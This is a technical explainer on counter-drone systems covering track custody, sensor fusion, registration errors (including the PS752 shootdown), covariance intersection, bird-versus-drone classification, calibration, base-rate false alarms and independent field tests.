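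Many measures of tracking quality do not detect a loss of custody. Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics*, documentation for an open-source tracking library, lists a standard set from a US military task force. Suppose two drones fly for 60 seconds and their tracks swap after 30. Completeness, the fraction of real objects with a track, is still 1. There are no spurious tracks, and the position error may be small. Two measures of continuity reveal the swap. The longest single track covers only half of each drone's flight, and the track assigned to each drone has changed once in 60 seconds.

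The library also scores whether tracks have the correct identity, but it uses only the last identity recorded for each track. A track that had the wrong identity for 50 seconds and the right one at the end would count as correct throughout.

Small drones are hard to follow even without a second object nearby. *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) explains that their weak echoes and slow flight also make it difficult for software to tell when to start and end their tracks. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) compared several trackers on recordings from a Thales radar designed to detect drones. The drones, some of which weighed about 4 kg, flew at distances from 250 m to more than 3 km. One tracker, GaPP-ReaCtion, had about 30 per cent fewer track breaks than a closely related version, twice the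 improvement it had shown on synthetic data. Another, DiGiT, followed the drones better overall but broke their tracks more often. In one flight, every method that tracked the drone reasonably well lost it at the same point.

A defender might therefore choose a different tracker for each purpose. DiGiT's better coverage helps warn people that a drone is nearby, but fewer breaks in the track may matter more for keeping a permission to fire attached to one drone.

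Camera research has similar gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) notes that tracking tests have usually assumed the drone is present in the first frame. In real use, software has to find the drone, follow it and find it again after it disappears. AntiUAV600, a newer collection of 600 thermal videos, does not give the software a starting position.

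The survey *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes Anti-UAV410, a set of 410 thermal videos used to test whether software can find a drone again after something has blocked the view. A video with only one drone cannot test whether the software confuses it with another. Anti-MUAV15 is closer to a test of custody because each frame contains two or three drones. The smallest is 12 by 5 pixels. The dataset has 16,269 frames at 15 frames per second, or about 18 minutes of video. A recent competition also required software to give each of several drones a unique identity.

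### A drone and a bird behind a building

A thought experiment shows what it takes to recover custody. An operator has permission to fire at a drone because it crossed a fence and ignored warnings. The drone flies behind a building from the left at 15 m/s, while a bird flies behind the same building from the right at 12 m/s. A few seconds later, one object comes out on the right at 14 m/s and another on the left at 13 m/s.

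A tracker that assumes straight flight will label the object on the right as the drone, but positions alone cannot rule out that the drone and the bird both turned back. Their speeds provide a little more evidence. If each object's speed typically changes by about 2 m/s while it is hidden, the observed speeds are about twice as likely if the objects crossed as if they turned back. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the object on the right is the drone is 68 per cent, and an operator who fired at it would have about a one in three chance of shooting at the bird.

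Better evidence comes from a feature that differs between the two objects and does not change while they are hidden. Suppose a camera distinguishes drones from birds correctly 95 per cent of the time, and it classifies the object on the right as a drone. If its errors are independent of the speed measurements, the probability that this object is the drone rises to about 98 per cent. A radio signal that the drone was transmitting before it disappeared could also identify it, provided the receiver can tell which object is now sending the signal. An unchanged track number is not evidence, because the tracker assigned it using the assumption in doubt.

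The camera can establish that an object is a drone, but the operator has permission to fire at the particular drone that crossed the fence. The camera would not help if the second object were another drone of the same model, and it cannot rule out a third drone that was already behind the building.

Whether that permission still holds therefore depends on what it covered. A reliable new classification may be enough if the permission covered any drone inside the fence. If it covered one drone because of what that drone did, the operator must also confirm that this is the same drone.

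Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which covers air operations generally, crews identify and locate a target, track it, and then obtain approval to engage. If they lose continuity of the track, they may have to repeat the identification and possibly the search. The word "may" leaves room for judgement about short gaps. At the engagement stage, crews must also confirm that the target is hostile.

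Permission to fire has to survive some missed detections, because sensors constantly miss small drones. If every miss cancelled the permission, the operator might never be able to fire. A more practical rule would suspend it when the track could plausibly have switched to another object. One missed scan in an empty sky would not trigger this rule, because there is only one candidate. After the crossing behind the building there are two, and the software can detect this from their overlapping gates and require a new identification before anyone fires.

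If the software keeps the old track number without a warning, the judgements attached to the track stay with it. In Lattice, for example, an operator's "hostile" label is stored on the entity, so a bird that took over the drone's track would appear as hostile on the screen. People can make the same kind of mistake, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did with track numbers before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If checking again with a camera takes 15 seconds, as in the earlier time budget, an operator who had 45 seconds to decide has 30 left.

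## Sensor fusion: deciding that several reports describe one object

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of an object, so the software must first work out which reports describe the same object. A camera, for example, can confirm a radar track only if it is pointing at the object the radar detected. If the software merges reports of two objects, it may give a bird the label of a drone flying behind it. A single aircraft appears on the screen as two if the software fails to merge the reports of it.

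### Levels of fusion

Designers can combine data at three points, which Tao and colleagues call data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion. In data-level fusion, every sensor sends its raw measurements to one computer. This preserves the most information but is highly susceptible to noise. In feature-level fusion, software at each sensor reduces the raw data to a list of numbers describing the object, and a single classifier takes all the lists as input. In decision-level fusion, software at each sensor classifies the object and sends only the result, such as "drone, probability 0.8".

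The levels need very different amounts of bandwidth. The small radar used in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues, 2026) records 256 samples per sweep, 128 sweeps per frame and 25 frames per second. If each sample takes 16 bits, the radar produces about 13 megabits of raw data per second. The other two rows of the table are based on an assumed list of 128 numbers per frame and an assumed 100-byte report every second.

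| Level | Data rate for one radar | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 13,000 kilobits per second | None |
| Feature | 100 kilobits per second | Anything the list does not describe |
| Decision | 0.8 kilobits per second | The evidence behind the conclusion |

Information lost at the decision level can change the outcome. Suppose a radar and a microphone each give a probability of 0.8 that an object is a drone, but each sends a report only above 0.9, so the central computer receives nothing. If the two sensors' errors are independent and the prior probability of a drone was 0.5, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Sending the probabilities would have taken only a few more bytes.

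Small military units have little bandwidth to spare, and they often send sensor data over the same radios as their voice traffic. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army officer Anthony Padalino reports that sensor data alone took up 70 per cent of a platoon's bandwidth at Project Flytrap, a counter-drone exercise in Germany. He gives neither the capacity of the network nor the number of sensors, so the figure illustrates the risk of congestion but is not enough to plan with. It helps to explain why designers send conclusions instead of raw data. A radio link of 1 megabit per second could not carry the raw output of even one radar like the one above.

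### One drone, three sensors

Suppose a drone is 1 km north of a site where a radar, a radio receiver and a camera stand side by side. The radar measures the drone's distance to within 5 m and its bearing to within 2 degrees. At 1 km, a 2-degree error moves the measured position about 35 m sideways, so the radar locates the drone much more precisely in distance than from side to side.

The receiver measures only a bearing, with an error of 3 degrees, or 52 m. The software weights the two bearings by their precision, as in the Kalman update, so the sideways error falls only slightly. The receiver mainly provides evidence that something in that direction is transmitting, and perhaps which model of drone it is. The camera does not measure distance either, but its bearing has an error of only 0.1 degrees, and it supplies an image.

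| Sensors combined | Distance error | Sideways error | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 5 m | 35 m | Distance and speed |
| Radar and receiver | 5 m | 29 m | A radio signal, perhaps the model |
| Radar, receiver and camera | 5 m | 2 m | Shape |

These figures apply only if all three sensors detected the same object. To check this, the software compares their bearings. If the radar's bearing is 0 degrees and the receiver's is 4, the difference is close to the √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 degrees expected from their errors, so the two reports could have come from the same object.

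Compatible reports can still come from different objects. A silent bird at 1 km and a transmitting drone 3 km away in the same direction would pass the same test, and the fused track would combine the bird's position with the drone's model. A second receiver 1 km to the east would expose the mistake, because from there the bird and the drone are 27 degrees apart.

### Registration

Software can compare reports only after registration, which aligns the sensors' positions, directions and clocks. A sensor carried by a vehicle or a soldier must keep sending its own position, according to the Modern War Institute article.

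Small errors in direction matter because they grow with distance. If a radar's idea of north is off by 1 degree, an aircraft 5 km away appears in the wrong place by

5,000 m × tan 1° ≈ 87 m

Suppose a second, correctly aligned radar stands beside it, and each has a random position error of 20 m. Their reports should typically differ by about 28 m, so a gate of three standard deviations extends to 85 m. The reports are 87 m apart, just outside the gate, so the software creates two tracks for one aircraft. When the aircraft is 2.5 km away, the gap is only 44 m and the tracks merge, so an operator would see two aircraft approach and one of them vanish.

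Collecting more data makes this worse. Averaging 100 independent reports from each radar cuts the random error from 20 m to 2 m but leaves the tracks 87 m apart, so the evidence for two aircraft looks stronger.

Engineers can find the error by observing objects whose positions they already know, such as airliners that broadcast their location. Observing several objects helps identify the cause, because each kind of error displaces them differently. An error in direction displaces distant objects more than near ones, an error in the sensor's own position displaces all objects equally, and a clock error displaces fast objects more than slow ones.

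### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board the Boeing 737 died. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack.

The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, attributed the attack on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 to a series of errors by the operator of a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. A forensic team of Canadian public servants reviewed that account in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), and also used classified intelligence.

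In the Iranian account, the crew moved the launcher 100 m before dawn and left its direction system misaligned by 105 degrees. (The board's interim report gave 107 degrees, according to Janes (2020).) The airliner was climbing away from the airport, southeast of the launcher, but on the operator's display it seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. A 105-degree error shifts the displayed position of an aircraft 10 km away by about 16 km.

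| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher (Iranian account) |
| 05:00–05:39 | Four airliners take off |
| 06:07 | The crew switches the launcher from standby to operation (Iranian account) |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator starts to analyse the object and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre (Iranian account) |
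| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator needed the coordination centre's approval to fire. According to the Iranian board, the operator's message never reached the centre and does not appear in its recordings. After 20 seconds without a reply, the operator concluded that the object was a threat and fired without approval. If a link is down, no reply will come whether the object is an airliner or a missile, so the silence was not evidence that the object was hostile.

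A senior Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The board's timeline has 43 seconds between the start of the analysis and the first launch. Hajizadeh also suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the message. The Government of Canada's team found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely, but could not confirm that the operator had sent a message. It also pointed out that a network failure should have affected other launchers.

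The misalignment explains only part of the mistake. It rotated the picture but should not have changed the aircraft's displayed speed or climb, and a climbing airliner moves differently from an incoming cruise missile. Missile experts told the Canadian team this, although the team did not know how precisely the launcher displayed altitude. The airliner's transponder was also working, but the team could not establish whether this launcher was equipped to read it.

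Civil radar had correct data on the flight, and the Iranian board wrote that a joint civil and military centre was receiving it. Neither the board nor the Canadian team produced evidence that this data reached the launcher.

Adding the civil data to the operator's screen might not have been enough. Fusion software that treated the launcher's alignment as correct would have shown two objects, an airliner leaving the airport and an unknown aircraft coming from Iraq. To find the error, the software or the crew would have had to establish that the launcher's radar detected nothing where the airliner was, and that rotating the radar's data by 105 degrees would make the two objects coincide.

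The four earlier departures could have revealed the same rotation, and they are central to the dispute over Iran's account. The board maintained that the launcher was on standby from 04:54 to 06:07, which would explain why its crew did not notice those flights. The Government of Canada's team found this hard to believe of a unit on high alert. It judged that the launcher was probably operating, that the earlier flights would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and that the unit's commanders very likely missed several chances to correct the error. The team also questioned why moving the launcher 100 m would upset its alignment, since such systems do not normally need recalibrating after so short a drive.

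Iran's investigation board treated military activity as outside its remit, so it did not examine the operator's training, the supervision of the launcher or the reason the communications failed. Fox and Van Themsche (2021) also disagreed with that limit in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement for Canada's Transportation Safety Board. They called the misalignment a plausible explanation but said Iran had provided no evidence for it.

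The critics accept parts of the account. The Canadian forensic team thought it likely that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. The team's claim about missed chances is partly an inference from Iran's stated procedures, because Iran did not release the launcher's recordings, which could show whether the radar was on when the earlier flights left.

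### Double counting

Connecting more units to a network can also make the same evidence count more than once. Suppose a radar reports a drone's position with a variance of 100 m², and two nodes relay the report to a command post. If the software there treats the two copies as independent measurements, it calculates a new variance of

1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50 m²

The standard deviation falls from 10 m to about 7 m, although the command post has learned nothing new. Ten copies would reduce it to about 3 m. The gate around the track would also shrink, and the software might then reject correct reports and lose track of the drone.

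Probabilities become inflated in the same way. If a camera gives a probability of 0.8 that an object is a drone, software that starts from even odds and counts that report three times will calculate odds of 64 to 1, or a probability above 0.98. An operator might think that three sensors had agreed.

If every report carries a unique identifier, the software can discard exact copies. This does not work once the nodes have combined the report into their own tracks. Two tracks may then share some of their evidence but not all of it, and the command post may not know how much. Loops are especially troublesome. One node sends its track to a second, which uses it to update its own track and sends the result back as apparent confirmation.

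Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a way to combine estimates when their overlap is unknown. Let a and b be two estimates of the same position, with covariances A and B. (A covariance is the equivalent of a variance for several dimensions.) The combined estimate x and its covariance P are:

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

x = P[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. Ordinary fusion adds the full information from both estimates, whereas here the two weights always sum to 1. For the relayed report, A and B are both 100, so

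1/P = ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100

and the variance stays at 100 m², as it should. If neither input understates its own error, the result does not either, whatever the overlap.

Covariance intersection is just as cautious when the reports are independent. Two separate radars with variances of 100 m² should give a combined variance of 50 m², a standard deviation of about 7 m, but covariance intersection still gives 100 m², or 10 m. If a gun needed a position error below 8 m before it could fire, the crew could fire at once using ordinary fusion but would have to wait for better data using covariance intersection.

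Less information is wasted when the sensors have different strengths. For example, one sensor might have a variance of 100 m² east to west and 900 m² north to south, while a second has the reverse.

| Method | East–west variance | North–south variance | Relative area of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 100 m² | 900 m² | 300 |
| Covariance intersection | 180 m² | 180 m² | 180 |
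| Ordinary fusion, if independent | 90 m² | 90 m² | 90 |

Covariance intersection makes the area of uncertainty smaller than either sensor could alone, but still twice as large as necessary if the sensors are independent. A designer who knows that two sensors share no data should therefore use ordinary fusion for that pair and keep covariance intersection for tracks of uncertain origin. Neither method corrects for a misaligned radar, because the radar's stated variance does not include the alignment error.

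### Radar with passive radio sensing

Engineers hope that future mobile-phone masts will also work as radars. Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*, tested how such a radar might work alongside passive radio receivers. They used a commercial drone-detection radar as a stand-in because it operates in a band under consideration for 6G networks. The receivers, on towers, located a drone by comparing when its signal reached each one.

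The team flew one six-rotor drone over a test site in North Carolina and combined the positions from both systems with a Kalman filter. Before fusion, it removed reports that differed greatly from the predicted track, along with all radar reports from beyond 800 m, where the radar's errors rose sharply.

| Data | Mean error | Largest error | Share of flight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, all reports | 472 m | 4,832 m | 95% |
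| Radio, after filtering | 26 m | 114 m | 58% |
| Radar, all reports | 26 m | 196 m | 100% |
| Radar, after filtering | 21 m | 97 m | 77% |
| Fused track | 22 m | 109 m | 100% |

Fusion filled the gaps that filtering had left in the radar data, mostly with radio reports from the part of the flight where the drone was far from the radar, but it did not make the track more accurate than the filtered data. Compared with the unfiltered radar data, which already covered the whole flight, fusion reduced the mean error modestly and the maximum error much more.

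Several choices probably made the results better than a defender could expect. Dickerson and colleagues estimated each sensor's error by comparing its reports with the drone's true position, which a defender would not know. They kept only the radar's longest continuous track, which is easy to pick out only after the flight. They also fitted the drone with a transmitter for the receivers to detect, but an intruder's drone may not transmit.

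The radar may also have caused some data to be counted more than once. It seems to smooth its reports with its own tracker, so each report probably reuses some of the data behind the previous one. A standard Kalman filter treats every report as new evidence and can therefore underestimate the error in the fused track.

### Radar with sound

Ganganath and colleagues used feature-level fusion to combine their small radar with a directional microphone. They recorded four models of DJI drone outdoors, and periods with no drone, then trained a neural network to detect a drone and name its model. They tested it on 15 per cent of the recorded data, then added artificial noise. In the noisy rows below, the signal is about four times as strong as the noise.

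| Sensors | Drone detected correctly | Model named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 77% | 16% |
| Sound alone | 99.9% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Sound alone, with noise | 78% | 25% |
| Both, with noise | 94% | 39% |

The radar helped most when noise degraded the sound. With both sensors, the network still detected drones fairly reliably, but it identified the drone's model correctly only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. Even when the signal was about 250 times as strong as the noise, the combined system's accuracy in identifying the model fell from 100 per cent to 60 per cent.

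The perfect score without noise is therefore a poor guide to performance in the field. The training and test data came from the same collection of flights and the same four models. The researchers did not include birds as a separate class and have not yet tested the method at long range.

Neither experiment tested whether the software could match reports correctly when several objects were close together. Dickerson and colleagues flew a single drone, so every genuine report came from the same object. Ganganath and colleagues trained their network to give one answer for each pair of radar and sound samples. If the radar detected a bird while the microphone picked up a drone, the network could not report two objects.

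## Object classification: telling birds, drones and aircraft apart

After the software matches several reports to one object, it has to classify that object as a bird, a drone or an airliner. If it mistakes a drone for a bird and hides birds from the screen, the operator gets no warning. Mistaking a bird for a drone wastes the operator's time and may waste an interceptor.

### Why radar confuses birds with drones

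A basic radar measures an object's position, its speed towards or away from the antenna, and the strength of its echo. A small quadcopter and a gull can match on all three, since both are a few tens of centimetres across, fly low and often move at 10 to 20 m/s. Echo strength is a poor guide to size because it changes greatly as the object turns. If engineers set the radar to ignore weak echoes from slow objects, it will miss small drones as well as birds.

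A radar can measure size more directly by transmitting over a wide band of frequencies. If c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve is

c / 2B

A radar with a bandwidth of 10 MHz can only resolve differences in distance of 15 m or more, so a bird and a drone each appear as a single point. *AirGuard* (Luo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mobile-phone mast working as a radar with a bandwidth of almost 2 GHz, which can resolve differences of less than 8 cm. At that resolution, a drone 35 cm across returns echoes from four or five distinct distances. Software can use this pattern, the range profile, to estimate the object's size and structure. But a network that used only range profiles mistook 17 per cent of simulated gulls and 38 per cent of simulated owls for drones.

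### Micro-Doppler

Rotors and wings move differently from the body that carries them, and the radar echo contains a trace of that movement. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by

f = 2v / λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. Micro-Doppler is the pattern of extra shifts that an object's moving parts produce around the main shift from its body.

The simulated mast transmits at 26 GHz, a wavelength of 1.15 cm, so an object approaching at 15 m/s shifts the echo by about 2,600 Hz. If the object is a drone with 12 cm rotor blades that turn 100 times a second, the blade tips move at 2π × 0.12 × 100 ≈ 75 m/s, and their echoes spread up to 13,000 Hz either side of the body's. If it is a bird with 30 cm wings that swing 45 degrees up and down five times a second, the wingtips reach about 7.5 m/s and the spread is 1,300 Hz. The bird's pattern also repeats five times a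 second, while the rotor's repeats hundreds of times.

The radar must observe the object long enough to record this pattern. A search radar with a beam 2 degrees wide that turns once a second illuminates each object for less than 6 milliseconds per turn. In that time the rotor makes about half a revolution, but the wing completes less than 3 per cent of a beat. A gliding bird doesn't beat its wings. Rotor blades are also small and often plastic, so their echo fades into the noise at a shorter distance than the body's, and beyond that distance a drone's echo is much like a gliding bird's.

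Many radars remove ground echoes by filtering out signals with no Doppler shift, as Ganganath and colleagues did in their experiment with a radar and a microphone. The same filter removes the echo from a hovering drone's body and leaves only the weak echoes from its rotors.

### Other features and their limits

| Feature | How it separates birds from drones | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Drones can hover or fly straight between set points, while many birds circle and turn irregularly | Migrating birds fly straight, and a pilot can fly a drone erratically |
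| Size | Large drones and aircraft are bigger than birds | Small drones are the size of birds |
| Heat | Motors and batteries form warm spots | Hot weather, heavy rain, fog, or a warm building behind the drone |
| Image | Rotors, wings and outline are visible | Distance, darkness, glare and motion blur |
| Radio signal | Birds do not transmit | Some drones do not transmit either |

Images of a target quickly lose detail as it gets farther away. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 10-degree view, each pixel covers about 9 cm at a distance of 1 km, and a 35 cm drone is about four pixels wide. In one video collection that Ding and colleagues describe, a drone filmed from only 150 m away covers 6 by 3 pixels.

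In an event camera, each pixel reports only changes in brightness, timed to within about a microsecond. Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues explain in *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) that this nearly eliminates motion blur and keeps a drone visible against a bright sky. Researchers have used such cameras to tell drones, birds and insects apart by how they move. Rain, snow and low light still cause difficulty.

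A recognised radio control signal from the object's direction is strong evidence of a drone, because no bird produces one, but the lack of a signal is only weak evidence of a bird.

### From features to class scores

Early classifiers applied rules that engineers wrote, such as a minimum rotor frequency. Most newer ones are neural networks, which contain many numbers that a computer adjusts during training on labelled examples.

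Luo and colleagues designed a small network, with about 150,000 such numbers. It takes 0.128 seconds of radar data as two images, one of the micro-Doppler pattern and one of the range profile over time. Three layers of small filters pass over each image and respond to local patterns such as stripes and edges. Further steps reduce each image to 32 numbers, join the two lists and convert them into two raw outputs, one for "drone" and one for "bird".

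A formula called softmax then turns the raw outputs into class scores that add up to 1. If the raw output for class i is zᵢ, its score is

score of class i = e^zᵢ / (sum of e^z over all classes)

The softmax formula converts raw outputs of 3 for "drone" and 1 for "bird" into scores of 0.88 and 0.12. The scores add up to 1 for any input, including pure noise.

### When a score is a probability

A class score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. For example, of all the objects that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.9 for "drone", 90 per cent are drones.

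Training tends to push scores too high. The usual penalty for an example is −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct class, so a score of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13. If training doubles the raw outputs from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the score rises to 0.98 and the penalty falls to 0.02, although the network still picks the same class. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore keep reducing its penalty by becoming more confident, and this confidence carries over to new objects, some of which it misclassifies.

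Engineers can check calibration with labelled objects that they kept out of training. Suppose 200 of these objects have drone scores near 0.9, but only 140 are drones. The true rate is 70 per cent, so the classifier is overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by the same number before the softmax step. With two classes, dividing by 2.6 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.7. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still gives the same answers.

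Calibration matters whenever another program applies a threshold to the score. Two sensors on a SAPIENT network may both report a confidence of 0.9 when one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. Luo and colleagues measured only accuracy, which does not reveal this difference, so their results cannot show whether their classifier's scores were calibrated.

### A thousand birds and one drone

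Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when birds greatly outnumber drones. Suppose 1,000 birds and one drone pass a site, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of drones and mislabels 1 per cent of birds. On average it gives 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is right is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

The same correction applies to a calibrated score. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of each class, and in such a mixture a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a drone. With 1,000 birds for every drone, the odds fall to 99 to 1,000, which is again a probability of 9 per cent.

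The 1 per cent error rate must also be measured per bird, not per radar scan. If the software classifies each bird once a second for a minute, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, 45 per cent of the birds will trigger at least one false alarm. In practice the errors are not independent, because a gliding bird may look like a drone in every scan. Averaging over many scans therefore removes some false alarms but leaves the most persistent ones.

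A stricter threshold can raise the share of alarms that are right. If it reduced the share of birds mislabelled as drones to 0.1 per cent and the share of drones caught to 90 per cent, 47 per cent of alarms would be right, but the system would miss one drone in ten instead of one in a hundred.

The real ratio of birds to drones varies by site. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that police detected 125 drone flights around the city's main airport in July 2021, or about four a day. If 1,000 birds also passed each day, the original classifier would give about four true alarms and ten false ones, so 28 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Only two of the 125 flights had approval, but the others were not necessarily hostile.

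Nine per cent is good enough if the alarm only turns a camera towards an object, because a wasted look takes only a few seconds, but it is not good enough to justify firing.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

Suppose the site adds a second sensor of equal quality and raises an alarm only when both sensors report a drone. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of the 10 birds that fool the first sensor will also fool the second, an average of 0.1 birds. Both sensors catch the drone 98 per cent of the time, so the probability that an alarm is right is

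0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

Almost all of this gain depends on the two sensors making errors independently. The table shows what happens if a bird that has fooled the first sensor is more likely than other birds to fool the second. For simplicity, both sensors are still assumed to catch 98 per cent of drones.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms per 1,000 birds | Probability that an alarm is right |
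|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 49% |
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
| 100% | 10 | 9% |

Weather is one reason different sensors produce errors at the same time. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), a paper from the EU-funded COURAGEOUS project, notes that fog and heavy rain degrade both ordinary and thermal cameras. In fog, classifications from the two cameras may agree because both images lack the detail that distinguishes a bird from a drone.

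Classifiers trained on the same kinds of objects can make the same mistakes. If developers train a camera classifier and a radar classifier on quadcopters and crows, both may misjudge a gull or a fixed-wing drone. Both classifiers also have little evidence at long range, because the camera captures only a few pixels of the object and the radar can no longer detect the rotors.

To measure whether two sensors' errors are independent, testers need to record both sensors observing the same birds and count how often both are wrong. If each sensor independently mislabels 1 per cent of birds, both should mislabel the same bird in only about one in ten tests of 1,000 birds. Three joint errors in one such test would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

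### Simulations and recordings

Recent research reports high accuracy, but in tests much easier than classifying objects in a real sky. Luo and colleagues simulated 3,600 flights using computer models of six types of drone and nine types of bird, then added 66 different samples of noise to each flight to produce 237,600 examples. Their network classified 99.4 per cent of the test examples correctly using both micro-Doppler and the range profile, 97.8 per cent using micro-Doppler alone and 95.3 per cent using the range profile alone.

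The combined network mislabelled about 0.8 per cent of birds on average, ranging from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent depending on the species. Among 1,000 birds drawn equally from the nine species, it would raise nearly eight false alarms, so with one drone present only 11 per cent of alarms would be right. Real performance could also be worse because of how the researchers made the data. If noisy copies of the same flight appeared in both the training and test sets, the network was partly tested on flights from its training. The simulated birds also flap according to simple equations, while real birds glide, turn and fly in flocks.

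*A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (Larrat, 2025) describes a network that combines radar, sound, ordinary video and thermal video to separate drones from birds, aeroplanes and helicopters. It used real recordings from two existing collections, and its average accuracy was 98.1 per cent. For each class, the network wrongly included an average of 0.46 per cent of the objects that belonged to other classes. If that rate applied to birds mistaken for drones, 1,000 birds would cause about five false alarms. With one drone among those birds, about 18 per cent of alarms would be right.

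The data limits what this result can prove. One collection, recorded at Swedish airports, has video and sound but no radar, so the radar data must come from other flights. A test that combines recordings of different objects cannot measure how often the sensors fail together. Some classes also appear in the data of only one sensor, so the network might recognise them partly by which sensor supplied the data, a clue that would not exist in the field. The drones in the Swedish recordings were no more than 200 m away, a distance that a drone flying at 20 m/s covers in 10 seconds.

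Without the microphone, the radar that Ganganath and colleagues tested was right 77 per cent of the time. Their outdoor recordings include 8,192 samples with a drone and 2,432 without, so a program that labelled every sample "drone" would also be right 77 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the samples without a drone to give both classes equal weight in training, which prevents the network from gaining accuracy there by always choosing "drone". However, an equal mixture is still very different from a sky with hundreds of birds for each drone.

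### Field tests

Independent tests of commercial products are rare. In 2023 Janes quoted Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy calling manufacturers' claims to detect 90 or 95 per cent of drones "worthless" because no standard test existed.

The most detailed public results come from an older exercise, a three-day test of 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport in September 2021 (INTERPOL, 2022). INTERPOL and the Norwegian police ran the test while more than 2,000 aircraft took off and landed. Suppliers operated their own equipment, and the testers compared recordings of the operators' screens with the drones' flight logs. The testers gave each system a code name. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone and up to 205 more for details such as its position, speed and model, and it lost 3 points for each false positive.

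Dividing the penalties by three gives the number of false positives for three of the radars:

| Radar | Flight time | False positives | False positives per hour | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGG | 23 minutes | 10 | 26 | 263 |
| LODUR | 20 minutes | 6 | 18 | 296 |
| TYR | 14 minutes | 9 | 38 | 368 |

All three radars detected the drone on every flight in the table. TYR had the best score despite having the highest rate of false positives, because the scoring gave so little weight to false alarms. INTERPOL itself remarks that a false positive could be considered comparable to the threat of an actual drone. The rates are rough, since each is based on two or three flights. The results do not identify what caused the false positives, but possible causes include birds, aircraft and vehicles on the ground. A fourth radar took part, but its listed penalties are identical to FRIGG's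 and do not match its total score.

A separate test included seven passive systems, all with radio receivers. Five had no false positives, and the other two had 19 between them. All seven ran at the same time, so differences in the surroundings are unlikely to explain the gap. The testers flew unmodified drones from a popular maker, whose signals are in most receivers' libraries. INTERPOL acknowledges that custom-built or modified drones might have produced different results.

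Averages can also leave out a complete miss. BRAGE had the highest published average in the test of combined sensors, 399, based on two flights that scored 397 and 400. That average excludes a third flight, on which BRAGE did not detect the drone and scored zero.

The COURAGEOUS project, in which INTERPOL was a partner, set out to create the standard method that De Cubber wanted. Its teams held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain with commercial and home-built drones that carried GPS loggers. Police pilots also flew routes that the companies did not know in advance. The project published the method but withheld the performance data as security-sensitive, so outsiders cannot use the trials to compare products.

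The method measures false positives by how long false tracks last, so one false track of ten minutes counts the same as 60 false tracks of ten seconds, although the short tracks interrupt an operator 60 times. A buyer needs to know both the number of false tracks and their duration.

The method also uses precision, the share of reported drone time that is real, which depends heavily on how often drones fly. Suppose that in an hour of testing a drone flies for 30 minutes, the system tracks it for 27, and false tracks last 3 minutes in total. Precision is 27/30, or 90 per cent. At a site where one drone flies for 3 minutes a day, the same system would produce 2.7 minutes of true tracks and 72 minutes of false ones each day, so its precision would be below 4 per cent.

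### Checking the European sightings of 2025

In late 2025, a wave of drone reports closed airports in several European countries. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) describes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, that mapped 144 suspected sightings between 2024 and 2026. The institute concluded that Russia had probably launched drones from ships. Only a few countries have confirmed any sightings.

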